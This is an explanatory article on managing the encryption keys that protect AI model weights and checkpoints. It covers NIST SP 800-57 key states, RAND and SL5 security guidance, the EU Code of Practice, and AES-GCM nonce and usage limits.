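# Managing the Encryption Keys of Protected AI Models, from Generation to Destruction

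## Model files, encryption keys and the systems that hold them

Key management means generating, storing, distributing, using and destroying the secret values that encrypt and decrypt data. AI developers need it because they encrypt the files that hold their trained models, so that a thief who steals a disk or copies a cloud storage bucket can't run the models. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), the draft sixth revision of SP 800-57 Part 1, the general key-management guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe gives no protection against an adversary who knows the combination. A safe can be drilled open if its owner forgets the combination, but files encrypted with a modern cipher can't be recovered without the key, so a developer who loses every copy of a key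 also loses the encrypted files.

### What there is to protect

In storage, a large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The statute also requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer.

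*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely used Safetensors model format as a readable header followed by raw numbers. The header gives the name, shape, data type and position of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix). The format deliberately holds no executable code, which protects people who download models from malware but also means that nothing in the file can check who is loading it.

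A thief who copies the file therefore needs only two other things to run the model, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied the theft of weights. One is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The other is the architecture, meaning which calculations happen in which order, and a thief might infer that from the structure of the weights. Training the same model from scratch is far more expensive. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

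Training leaves many more files behind. A run lasts months on thousands of processors and is often interrupted. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3 in which unexpected failures caused 419 of 466 interruptions. The training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can resume. A checkpoint is far bigger than the finished model. *TierCheck* counts 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, and 12 for a 32-bit master copy of it plus two 32-bit running averages that the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) needs to resume smoothly. *LLMTailor* (2026) likewise puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Some frameworks leave out the 16-bit copy. The checkpoint format in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) stores three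 4-byte values per parameter. For a model of 166.7 billion parameters, each set of values takes up 621 GiB, and all three take up about 2 TB.

Someone who steals a late checkpoint gets a nearly finished model and what they need to resume training from exactly that point, which the deployed file does not provide. Developers keep many checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training history, saves one at least every 1,000 steps, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for a single small model.

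Compressed copies are easier to overlook. Quantising a model means storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model is a quarter of the size and still works. A thief may even prefer it because it needs less hardware to run. At 16 bits, the weights of a trillion-weight model alone fill the memory of 25 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each, while the 4-bit version fits on a single server with eight of them.

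A fine-tuned model is one that someone has trained further on their own data. Often the extra training produces only a small add-on file, called an adapter, that the software loads on top of the unchanged base model. Zhu and colleagues point out that models adapted on medical, legal or financial data tend to inherit the sensitivity of that data. An adapter for a secret base model is of little use to someone who lacks the base. But if the base is public, the adapter is the only part left to protect, and it needs its own key.

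Once a developer has openly published a model's weights, they have no secrecy left for a key to protect.

### Keys, and where they live

A cryptographic key is a value that controls what an encryption algorithm does, so that only someone with the right key can reverse the operation. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts. Developers encrypt model files with AES, the standard symmetric algorithm, because it is fast. Public-key encryption uses a pair of related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret but can share the public key freely, because nobody can work out the private key from it. Public-key encryption is too slow for terabytes of weights, so developers use it to send a small secret, such as a symmetric key, to a machine that has published a public key. They also use key pairs for digital signatures, which the owner creates with the private key and anyone with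 the public key can verify.

Model protection usually combines two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the model file, and a key-encryption key (KEK) encrypts, or "wraps", the DEK. The wrapped DEK can be stored next to the encrypted file because it is useless without the KEK. SP 800-57 uses the term "key-wrapping key" for a KEK that also protects the integrity of the keys under it. The second layer lets a developer replace the KEK by re-encrypting only the DEK, which is 32 bytes long if it is a 256-bit key, instead of terabytes of model data.

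Zhu and colleagues built a file format, CryptoTensors, on this pattern. Each tensor gets its own random DEK, a master key wraps all the DEKs, and the file's header stores the wrapped DEKs. (The master key in CryptoTensors is a KEK, whereas NIST uses "master key" for a key from which other keys are derived.) Someone who copies the file but lacks the master key cannot load the encrypted tensors. They can still read the tensors' names and shapes, because the header is left readable so that ordinary software can index the file. The names and shapes reveal a good part of the architecture, though RAND regards the architecture as harder to keep secret than the weights.

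Most developers keep the KEK in a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and performs operations with them for authorised callers. A machine that needs a DEK sends the wrapped version to the KMS and gets the DEK back, while the KEK stays in the KMS. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that decrypting the weights then requires a permission in the KMS's access policy rather than knowledge of the key. Staff have no key to copy or lose, but an attacker who can edit the policy can decrypt the weights without seeing the KEK.

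A KMS often relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and uses them internally without revealing them. An HSM is the hardware version of what Barker and Barker call a cryptographic module, which may be hardware, software, firmware or a mixture, inside a defined boundary. The distinction matters when reading a vendor's certificate, because a module that conforms to the standard may be only a software library.

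The machine that receives the DEK is a weak point too, because its administrators can normally read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates so that neither the machine's operator nor the operating system's kernel should be able to read its contents. The hardware also switches off debugging tools inside the TEE. To show an outsider what the TEE is running, the machine produces an attestation, a document that contains hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the TEE's software and that the machine signs with a key rooted in the hardware. A KMS can require an attestation before it releases a DEK. AI models run mostly on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protected area has to extend to them. Nvidia's H100 is one accelerator with built-in support for this.

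Every key has a cryptoperiod, the period during which it is authorised for use. A key can be compromised or lost before that period ends. Barker and Barker define a compromise as the unauthorised disclosure, modification, substitution or use of sensitive key information, such as a secret key. An attacker who swaps one key for another has compromised the original, even without reading it. An engineer who deletes a key by mistake has lost it. No outsider learns anything, but the developer can no longer decrypt the files without a backup of the key.

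### At rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on disks, tapes and storage buckets. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines, usually with TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. Both are routine, but neither protects a model while it is running.

Running a model, or inference, means turning the user's input into numbers and multiplying them by the weights, layer after layer. A processor cannot do this with AES ciphertext, because multiplying encrypted weights produces meaningless results. The weights must therefore stay decrypted in the processor's memory for as long as the model runs, which for a busy service is all the time. A TEE protects the weights in use by isolating this memory, but they remain readable inside it.

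Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to decrypt data before computing on it, because encrypted numbers can be added and multiplied and the result is correct once decrypted. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. It has since become much faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base, a language model of about 110 million parameters, on encrypted input in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with a reported 602 seconds for an earlier system. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds on one H100 to process a 128-token input with Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. *TurboFHE* did a comparable job in 22 to 41 seconds on eight GPUs, depending on the GPU type. These times cover a single pass over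 the input, and a long answer needs a further pass for each token.

This speed does not help the owner of secret weights, however, because both systems encrypt the user's input and leave the weights in plaintext on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. If the weights were encrypted too, most of the work would be multiplying two ciphertexts, which takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number. A trillion-parameter model is also 125 times larger than the one in these tests. The judgement of June 2025 therefore still holds for model weights.

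### Who is involved

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference service. The model owner is usually the organisation that trained the model, but may be one that fine-tuned it on proprietary data. The service provider supplies the machines, and often the KMS and storage too. The customer, whom the white paper calls the data owner or end user, sends inputs and receives outputs. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two parties, the customer wants to hide the inputs and outputs from them, and the provider wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see this information.

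One organisation can fill more than one role. A developer with its own data centre is both owner and provider. A customer that runs a licensed model on its own premises is also the provider. This is difficult for the owner because the encryption is meant to keep the model from the customer, who has physical possession of the machine.

The owner ultimately wants custody of the model, which means knowing where every usable copy is and who can use it, and being able to enforce limits on that use. Encryption helps the owner keep custody but does not guarantee it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an insecure backup of the weights, which defeats the confidentiality of even a carefully built inference system.

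### A worked example

The following case is invented, but its proportions are realistic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and the checkpoint size follows the 14 bytes of Han and colleagues. A developer has a model of 1 trillion parameters and keeps these copies:

| Copy | Bytes per parameter | Size of each | Number | Total |
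| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model, one copy in each of four cloud regions | 2 | 2 TB | 4 | 8 TB |
| 4-bit copy at one customer's site | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1 | 0.5 TB |
| Training checkpoints | 14 | 14 TB | 500 | 7,000 TB (7 PB) |

Nearly all the bytes are in the checkpoints, which customers never use. Only the smallest item is on hardware that the developer does not control. If each of the 505 copies had its own 256-bit DEK, the DEKs would total about 16 kilobytes, and anyone who held them all could decrypt any of the 7 petabytes they could reach.

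The developer manages each key from generation to destruction. It generates the keys and encrypts the files, then records every key and every copy of the model in an inventory. It releases keys to the machines that may run the model. While the model is in service, the developer rotates keys, replaces algorithms that have weakened, and keeps backups and archives from which it can recover a lost key. If a key is compromised, the developer revokes it, which means telling everyone who relies on the key to stop using it even though its cryptoperiod has not ended, and works out what the compromise exposed. When the developer retires the model, it destroys the keys and gathers evidence that no usable copy remains.

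## What NIST SP 800-57 and other standards require

SP 800-57 is general guidance that applies to encrypted models in the same way as to any other stored data. NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* lists its three parts. Part 1 covers the types, lifetimes, protection and destruction of keys, and contains most of what a model owner needs. Part 2 is for organisations that have to write key-management policies and plans. Part 3 helps administrators, installers and buyers with the cryptographic features of particular products and protocols. NIST last revised Part 3 in January 2015. In 2025 it asked for comments on Parts 2 and 3, which may lead to new versions.

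The guidance binds US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Other organisations may follow it voluntarily, so a private AI developer has to comply only if a contract, a regulator or its own policy requires it to.

Barker and Barker use "shall" for a requirement of a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) or something an organisation must do to claim conformance. They use "should" for an important recommendation, and ignoring it could have undesirable results. Under the Revision 6 draft, an organisation "shall" record every change in a key's state but only "should" record each use of an active key. A developer could therefore conform without logging which servers used its model's key, although an investigator would want that log first.

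Accredited laboratories test algorithms and cryptographic modules against NIST's standards, but there is no such test for an organisation's practice under SP 800-57. A developer's statement that it "conforms to SP 800-57" is its own claim, and anyone judging that claim has to check the developer's practice against each "shall" sentence.

Revision 5 of SP 800-57 Part 1, published in May 2020, is the version to hold a developer to. NIST published a draft of Revision 6 on 5 December 2025 and took comments until 5 February 2026. *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, a guide from the vendor Encryption Consulting, reports that the draft was still not final in September 2026 and advises readers to follow Revision 5 and plan for Revision 6. NIST's policy also keeps current requirements in force until the new publication is complete.

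### Phases and states

NIST divides the life of a key into four phases. Within each phase, a key is in a state that determines what anyone may do with it. Revision 5 describes six states, and the Revision 6 draft drops one of them, "deactivated".

| State | Phase | May it encrypt? | May it decrypt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-activation | Pre-operational | No | No |
| Active | Operational | Yes, unless designated for decryption only | Yes, unless designated for encryption only |
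| Suspended | Operational | No | Sometimes, if the encryption predates the suspension |
| Deactivated (Revision 5 only) | Post-operational | No | Yes, until the period for decryption ends |
| Compromised | Post-operational | No | Sometimes, under tight control |
| Destroyed | Destroyed | No | No |

A key's state applies across the whole system, not to one device's copy. If 200 servers hold a DEK and one of them deletes it, the key is still active.

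Suppose that on Monday the developer's HSM generates the DEK for one of the four regional copies in the worked example. The key enters the pre-activation state, and the developer records the event and adds the key to its inventory. Nobody may encrypt or decrypt with the key yet, except to confirm that the right party holds it. When the developer encrypts the 2 TB file on Tuesday, the key becomes active and its cryptoperiod begins.

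NIST SP 800-57 splits a symmetric key's cryptoperiod into an originator-usage period, when the key may encrypt, and a recipient-usage period, when it may decrypt what it encrypted earlier. The two can overlap. The split accommodates keys that protect AI models. Encrypting a copy of a model takes hours at most, and the key may never encrypt anything again, but the inference servers need it for decryption as long as that copy is in service, perhaps two years.

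Suppose the developer ends the DEK's originator-usage period. Under Revision 5, the key then becomes deactivated and enters the post-operational phase, which NIST describes as the phase for keys no longer in normal use, even though servers still fetch this key every day. Decryption also still works, though an administrator who takes "deactivated" to mean "switched off" would expect it to fail. The Revision 6 draft is clearer because it keeps the key active, for decryption only, until the recipient-usage period ends or nobody needs the key any more.

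A key's state also limits how the developer can respond to a suspected compromise. Suppose that in the fifth month the developer finds an unexplained request for the DEK in a log. If the key is active, the developer can suspend it while investigating and reactivate it if the request proves harmless. Revision 5's state diagram has no route from deactivated to suspended. A deactivated key can only become compromised or destroyed, so the developer would have to declare a compromise or leave the key as it is. Both revisions present the diagram as an example that organisations can adapt, and a developer working under Revision 5 would do well to add the missing route to its own policy.

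Neither revision specifies how much suspicion justifies revoking and replacing a key. Both require an organisation to treat a key as compromised once its secrecy "becomes suspect", but both also give a suspected compromise as a reason to suspend the key and investigate first. The developer has to set that threshold itself, preferably before an incident.

If the investigation confirms a leak, the developer revokes the DEK and notifies everyone who holds it. The developer may no longer encrypt anything with that key, but may still use it under controlled conditions to decrypt the file and encrypt it again under a new key before destroying the old one.

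The draft is stricter about KEKs. Barker and Barker list the key types that an organisation shall destroy immediately when it suspects a compromise, and the list includes symmetric keys that wrap other keys for storage, such as the KEK in envelope encryption. A developer that followed this rule literally and destroyed its KEK before wrapping the DEKs under a new one would lose every model file under that KEK, unless it had another copy of the DEKs. The stricter rule for storage may be a drafting error, because the draft lets symmetric keys that wrap other keys for transmission continue to unwrap them. Revision 5 also requires organisations to destroy compromised secret keys, but not immediately.

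A key can move back from suspended to active because both states belong to the operational phase, but it can't return to an earlier phase. NIST doesn't explain this rule, but there are clear reasons for it. Before activation, the developer can be sure that the key hasn't protected anything, and no procedure can restore that certainty once the key is in use. A compromised key can't become secret again. There is also little reason to bring back a key retired from encryption, since attackers have had longer to steal it and generating a new one takes almost no effort. NIST says a key "shall not be able" to return, so the KMS itself has to block the move, and a written policy is not enough.

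A developer may need to fetch an old key from an archive to read an old checkpoint. The draft still keeps such a key in the post-operational phase, where it may decrypt the checkpoint but not encrypt a new one. The international standard ISO/IEC 11770-1 is looser, because its simpler model of pending, active and post-active keys includes a step for reactivation.

### What else Revision 6 changes

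Most of the other changes concern algorithms. The draft adds Ascon, a family of lightweight algorithms, and the public-key algorithms in FIPS 203, 204 and 205, which are designed to resist quantum computers. It marks the older algorithms Triple DES and DSA as disallowed. Revision 5 had a table of dates for how long each security strength would remain acceptable. The draft instead refers readers to SP 800-131A, a separate publication on retiring algorithms. It also adds text on ending a key's cryptoperiod when NIST disallows its algorithm.

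Barker and Barker also separate keys that protect other keys in storage from keys that two parties use to establish a shared key. Revision 5 covered both in one entry, but a KEK for model files now has its own entries for protection, backup and destruction.

A new section covers the places where an organisation might keep keys, from HSMs to flash drives, smart cards and paper. It includes arrangements with cloud providers. In double key encryption, the customer's stored key material is protected by two keys, one of them the provider's, and both are needed to use it. In "hold your own key", the customer keeps the key and sends the provider only encrypted data. This works well for checkpoints in cloud storage, but it can't by itself support inference in the same cloud, because the provider's GPUs need the decrypted weights.

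### Related standards

Part 1 requires an organisation to encrypt a stored secret key with a validated cryptographic module, keep it inside a validated module, or put it in secure storage with controlled access, such as a safe. FIPS 140-3, the standard for validating modules, has four security levels. Level 1 allows ordinary software. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, and Level 3 requires the module to respond to tampering, for instance by erasing its secrets when someone opens the case. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that use extreme temperatures or voltages. A vendor's claim of "FIPS validation" is therefore of little use without the level, and it doesn't cover the KMS's access policy, which determines who can use the keys. The edition also matters, since NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to its historical list in September 2026.

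SP 800-130 and SP 800-152 cover the key management system as a whole. SP 800-130 is a framework of topics that the system's designer must address and document, but it leaves most of the choices to the designer. SP 800-152 builds on that framework and fixes many of those choices for federal systems. SP 800-57 refers to SP 800-152 for details such as the minimum contents of the log entry when a key changes state.

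ISO/IEC 11770 is a series of international standards, most of which specify protocols for two or more parties to establish a shared key. It is useful to a developer that has to agree on a key with a customer or cloud provider outside the United States. ISO/IEC 27002 is broader and less technical. Its control on cryptography calls for rules for each stage of a key's life. It also covers how to handle a legal demand for a key, which engineers tend to forget. Many companies are already certified under the related standard ISO/IEC 27001, and their auditors use the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002.

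The Key Management Interoperability Protocol (KMIP), from the standards body OASIS, defines the messages that a program sends to a key server to create, fetch, activate, revoke or destroy a key. KMIP lets a developer switch KMS vendors without rewriting the software that loads its models. It doesn't specify who should receive a key. Its list of key states includes "deactivated", so developers who adopt Revision 6 will still see that term in products.

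### Guidance written for AI models

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below. Two groups have since turned levels from the study into lists of controls, both starting from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems. The catalogue's key management control, SC-12, requires an organisation to manage keys according to requirements the organisation defines, and it cites SP 800-57 as a reference. NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems. An overlay is a set of additions to the catalogue for a particular use.

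RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them for organisations to implement in steps within six to 12 months. SL3 is the most realistic AI-specific target for a developer without government-grade facilities.

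A separate RAND guide to securing AI systems lists "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only" as its first control for weights, and recommends restricting that access by role and privilege. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, from the same guide, calls for secure enclaves during processing and for secret managers to protect API keys. An API key is a credential that lets a program call a service, so it is more like a password than a DEK. A developer that puts its API keys in a secret manager still has to protect the keys that encrypt its models.

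Level 5 is far more demanding. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

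The draft puts systems that handle the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. An SP 800-53 control on key storage offers a choice of safeguards, and the draft selects "hardware-protected key store". Each AI accelerator in an enclave must keep the keys it uses for attestation and data decryption in a secure element that the host computer cannot access.

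Thiergart and colleagues also ask for two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. The developer can enforce this with split knowledge, where each person holds only part of a secret, or with an approval workflow. For weight operations, one of the two approvers must hold the highest of the task force's five clearance levels. Traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

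Some of this cannot be bought yet. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory isolation, but note that on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators this depends on a TEE in the main processor. They also note that commercial vendors don't promise to resist physical attacks. They leave open whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against such an attacker, or whether developers need equipment certified by the US National Security Agency, which only the government and its contractors can get. In addition to keys, they rely on a hardware limit on outgoing bandwidth, which is supposed to make copying the weights out of an enclave impractically slow even if every other defence fails.

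The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, has more legal weight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). Each signatory sets the security goal that determines what is adequate. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, the measures include protecting unreleased parameters and guarding against insiders.

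The commitment lasts until the developer makes the parameters publicly downloadable or securely deletes them. It exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. The commitment can therefore stop covering an older proprietary model while its owner still wants to keep it secret.

Under an appendix to the Code, signatories should keep a registry of every device and location that stores model parameters, and encrypt the parameters in transport and storage with at least 256-bit security. They should store the keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that creates and stores keys for the computer it is part of. They may load decrypted parameters only into memory that loses its contents when the power is off, and only for legitimate use. They should also protect parameters in use with attested TEEs.

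The requirement "stored on a TPM" covers devices with very different levels of protection. Barker and Barker describe five kinds of TPM. The strongest is a separate tamper-resistant chip that may match a Level 2 or 3 module, while the weakest is an emulator with no more protection than any other program. The TPM 2.0 specification includes AES-128, but stronger algorithms may be optional. Part 1 requires key wrapping to be at least as strong as the protection the data needs, and a TPM limited to AES-128 can't wrap a DEK at 256-bit strength. A signatory should check which TPM it has before relying on this measure. The Code allows alternatives that achieve the same objective, and a KMS backed by an HSM would presumably qualify.

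The AI-specific documents give the most guidance on where keys and weights may be located. For the later tasks in a key's life, a developer has to use SP 800-57. In the table below, a dash means that neither the SL5 draft nor the EU Code has a key-specific measure for that task.

| Task | SP 800-57 Part 1 | Other general standards | AI-specific guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generate keys | Use a validated module and record the event | FIPS 140-3 sets the module's requirements | Thiergart and colleagues: give each accelerator a hardware identity key |
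| Encrypt the model | Use an approved algorithm of sufficient strength | ISO/IEC 27002: set rules for the use of cryptography | EU Code: at least 256-bit security; RAND: encrypt the weights |
| Store keys | Wrap them, keep them in a validated module, or lock them in a safe | FIPS 140-3 levels grade the physical protection | Thiergart and colleagues: hardware store closed to the host; EU Code: TPM |
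| Keep an inventory | List long-term keys as soon as they exist | SP 800-152: log changes of state | EU Code: registry of devices and locations that hold parameters |
| Release keys | Protect keys in transit as strongly as the data requires | KMIP: standard messages for requesting keys | Thiergart and colleagues: two-person approval; EU Code: decrypt only into non-persistent memory |
| Rotate keys | Stop encrypting with a key when its originator-usage period ends | ISO/IEC 27002: rules for changing keys | – |
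| Back up and archive keys | Keep backups during the cryptoperiod and archive keys needed afterwards | ISO/IEC 27002: rules for recovering lost keys | – |
| Respond to a compromise | Revoke the key and notify everyone who holds it | KMIP: a message for revocation | – |
| Destroy keys | Destroy secret keys that nobody needs, and keep their records for audit | KMIP: a message for destruction | EU Code: protect the parameters until their secure deletion or public release |

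## Generating keys and encrypting the model files

Before encrypting a model, a developer has to decide how many files will share a key. It then generates the key, encrypts the file in chunks, wraps the key, checks that everything decrypts, and only then deletes the plaintext. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because a badly encrypted file usually still decrypts and runs.

### Generating the DEKs

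SP 800-57 requires a validated cryptographic module to generate the keys. The simplest way to comply is to request each DEK from a KMS backed by a validated HSM (where the KMS should run depends on who controls the inference servers). Many KMSs return the DEK in two forms: in plaintext for immediate use, and wrapped under the KEK for storage. The plaintext DEK has to leave the HSM because HSMs are built for small operations and would take far too long to encrypt terabytes. An ordinary server does the bulk encryption, so its AES library must also be a validated module.

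That library will probably use AES-GCM, a method that encrypts data and also computes a tag, a short checksum that nobody can forge without the key. If anyone alters the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), also known as NIST SP 800-38D, sets the rules for GCM. Every possible key must be about equally likely, so that a new key almost certainly differs from all earlier ones. Software can break this rule by accident. For example, restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot may also restore the state of its random number generator, causing it to generate the same key twice.

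### How many files share a key

SP 800-57 advises limiting how much data one key protects, partly so that someone who steals the key can read less. The worked example has 505 copies but only 502 distinct files: the full model (stored in four regions), the 4-bit model at the customer's site, and 500 checkpoints. The developer could assign keys to these files in several ways.

| One DEK for each ... | DEKs | What one stolen DEK decrypts | Work |
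| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 1 | Everything | One key to track, but replacing it means re-encrypting about 7 PB |
| Model version | 501 | The finished model in both formats, or one checkpoint | 501 keys to track |
| Distinct file | 502 | One file, in every place that stores it | 502 keys to track |
| Copy | 505 | One copy | 505 keys to track, and four separate encryptions of the full model |

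Using a single data encryption key (DEK) for all the files is a bad idea because the customer's server needs a DEK to run its 4-bit model. The least trusted machine in the example would then hold the key to every checkpoint. With one DEK per model version, the server could not decrypt the checkpoints, but its DEK would still decrypt the full 16-bit model of the same version.

One DEK per distinct file is a better choice here than one per copy, and it requires 502 DEKs under one KEK. Giving each of the four regional copies its own DEK would add little security, since they contain the same weights and a thief needs only one of them. It would let the developer withdraw one region's key without affecting the others, but the encrypted files would no longer be identical, so a region that lost its file couldn't use another region's copy without that region's key. If the developer later sells the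 4-bit model to more customers, it should encrypt each customer's copy with a different DEK, even though the weights are the same. One customer's leaked DEK then won't open another's file, and the developer can tell whose DEK leaked.

Tracking 502 keys is hardly more work than tracking one, because software keeps the records. CryptoTensors divides the model more finely, with a DEK for each tensor. However many DEKs there are, an attacker who gains permission to use the KEK can still decrypt all 502 files. The KMS's policy should therefore specify which DEKs each server may unwrap, or the developer should use a separate KEK for the checkpoints.

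### Encrypting in chunks

AES transforms 16 bytes at a time. To encrypt a longer file with GCM, the program picks a nonce, usually 96 bits long, which must never repeat under the same key. It attaches a 32-bit counter to the nonce and encrypts the pair with AES, which gives 16 bytes of "keystream". The program XORs the keystream with 16 bytes of the file, then adds one to the counter and moves on to the next 16 bytes. XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and repeating it with the same keystream restores the original.

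The counter eventually runs out, so Dworkin limits one encryption call to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. A 2 TB file therefore needs at least 30 calls, each with its own nonce. Smaller chunks are more practical because a server shouldn't use decrypted weights until it has checked the tag, and with 64 GiB chunks it would have to hold 64 GiB before using any of them. Long chunks also make forgery slightly easier. Dworkin estimates an attacker's chance of forging a tag as roughly the number of 16-byte blocks divided by 2^t, where t is the tag length in bits. With a 128-bit tag, that is 2^−96 for a 64 GiB chunk and 2^−106 for a 64 MiB chunk.

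| File | Size | Fewest possible calls | Chunks of 64 MiB | Full encryptions within 2^32 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit model | 0.5 TB | 8 | 7,451 | about 576,000 |
| Full model | 2 TB | 30 | 29,803 | about 144,000 |
| Checkpoint | 14 TB | 204 | 208,617 | about 20,600 |

The last column matters only if the program chooses its nonces at random. Random nonces can repeat, so to keep the chance of a repeat below 2^−32, Dworkin limits such a key to 2^32 calls in total across all the machines that encrypt with it. A developer who uses each DEK to encrypt one file once stays far below that limit. For the 2 TB model, the chance that any two of the 29,803 nonces match is less than one in 10^20. The tags add less than half a megabyte to the file.

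The cap doesn't apply to 96-bit nonces built from a counter. Dworkin suggests 32 bits that identify the device or context, followed by a 64-bit counter, which could be the chunk number. These nonces can't collide by chance, but they repeat if a program restarts its counter or if two servers start at zero under the same identifier. A developer who uses them should generate a new DEK whenever an encryption job restarts. Validated modules have to generate their nonces internally, so a program that supplies its own chunk numbers may fall outside the validation. In that case, random nonces from the module are simpler.

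### What a repeated nonce gives away

Two chunks with the same DEK and nonce also have the same keystream. An attacker who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels it out and gets the XOR of the two plaintexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Model weights are especially vulnerable to keystream reuse. Some networks contain many weights that are exactly zero, and wherever one plaintext is zero, XORing the two ciphertexts gives the other plaintext. Naskar (2026) uses this argument in *TESSERA*, a design for chips that decrypt weights as they read them from memory, to rule out any scheme with a fixed counter. If one of the two files is public, such as an open model that the developer fine-tuned, the attacker knows P₁ and can calculate all of P₂.

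Reusing a nonce with the same key also undermines the authentication tags. GCM computes a tag by treating the ciphertext blocks as coefficients of a polynomial in a secret value H, which depends only on the key, and then masking the result with keystream. Two tags made with the same nonce have the same mask, so XORing the tags removes it and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. Dworkin warns that an attacker is likely to find H and can then make valid tags for any ciphertext. An attacker who also knows the original weights can replace them with weights of their own choosing.

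A developer who can't guarantee unique nonces can use AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of AES-GCM that tolerates some repeats. According to the IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, AES-GCM-SIV decrypts within 5% of the speed of AES-GCM but encrypts at about two-thirds of the speed. That is a reasonable trade-off for a model, because the developer encrypts it once and servers load it many times.

### How much data one key can encrypt

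GCM also weakens gradually as a key encrypts more data, even if no nonce repeats. Dworkin suggests a limit of 2^64 blocks for most applications, or about 295 million terabytes. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, an IRTF draft (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026), gives formulas that lead to much lower limits. The formulas bound the probability that an attacker can distinguish the ciphertext from random data, and the draft leaves the acceptable probability to each application. For a single key that encrypts s blocks in q calls, the bound is (s + q + 1)² / 2^129. At the draft's illustrative target of 2^−50, one key could encrypt the 2 TB model about six times but couldn't encrypt a 14 TB checkpoint even once.

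Günther and colleagues forbid using that formula with several keys. For 256-bit keys, and nonces that start with at least 32 random bits and then count upwards, they give the bound (q + v) × L × B / 2^127. Here q is the number of calls under all keys, v is the number of forgery attempts, L is the length of the longest chunk, in blocks, and B is the most blocks any one key encrypts. The 502 files come to about 104 million chunks. If nobody attempts a forgery, the bound is about one in 440 billion.

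That misses the 2^−50 target, which is about one in a quadrillion. To meet it, the developer would need a new DEK for every 5.5 GB, or about 1.3 million DEKs. This hardly seems worthwhile, because distinguishing ciphertext from random data is a much smaller breach than reading the weights. Günther and colleagues also accept that a higher probability may be tolerable when the attacker isn't after one particular key. Theft of a DEK is the more likely danger, and using 502 keys already limits the damage.

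NIST is revising Dworkin's standard. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that workshop participants saw the cap of 2^32 calls as a significant problem. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed wGCM, a wider variant that would work on 32-byte blocks and might allow 2^64 calls per key. NIST also plans to drop GCM tags shorter than 96 bits. It published no draft text with the second call, so the 2007 limits still apply. Developers who use 128-bit tags have nothing to change.

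### Binding each chunk to its place

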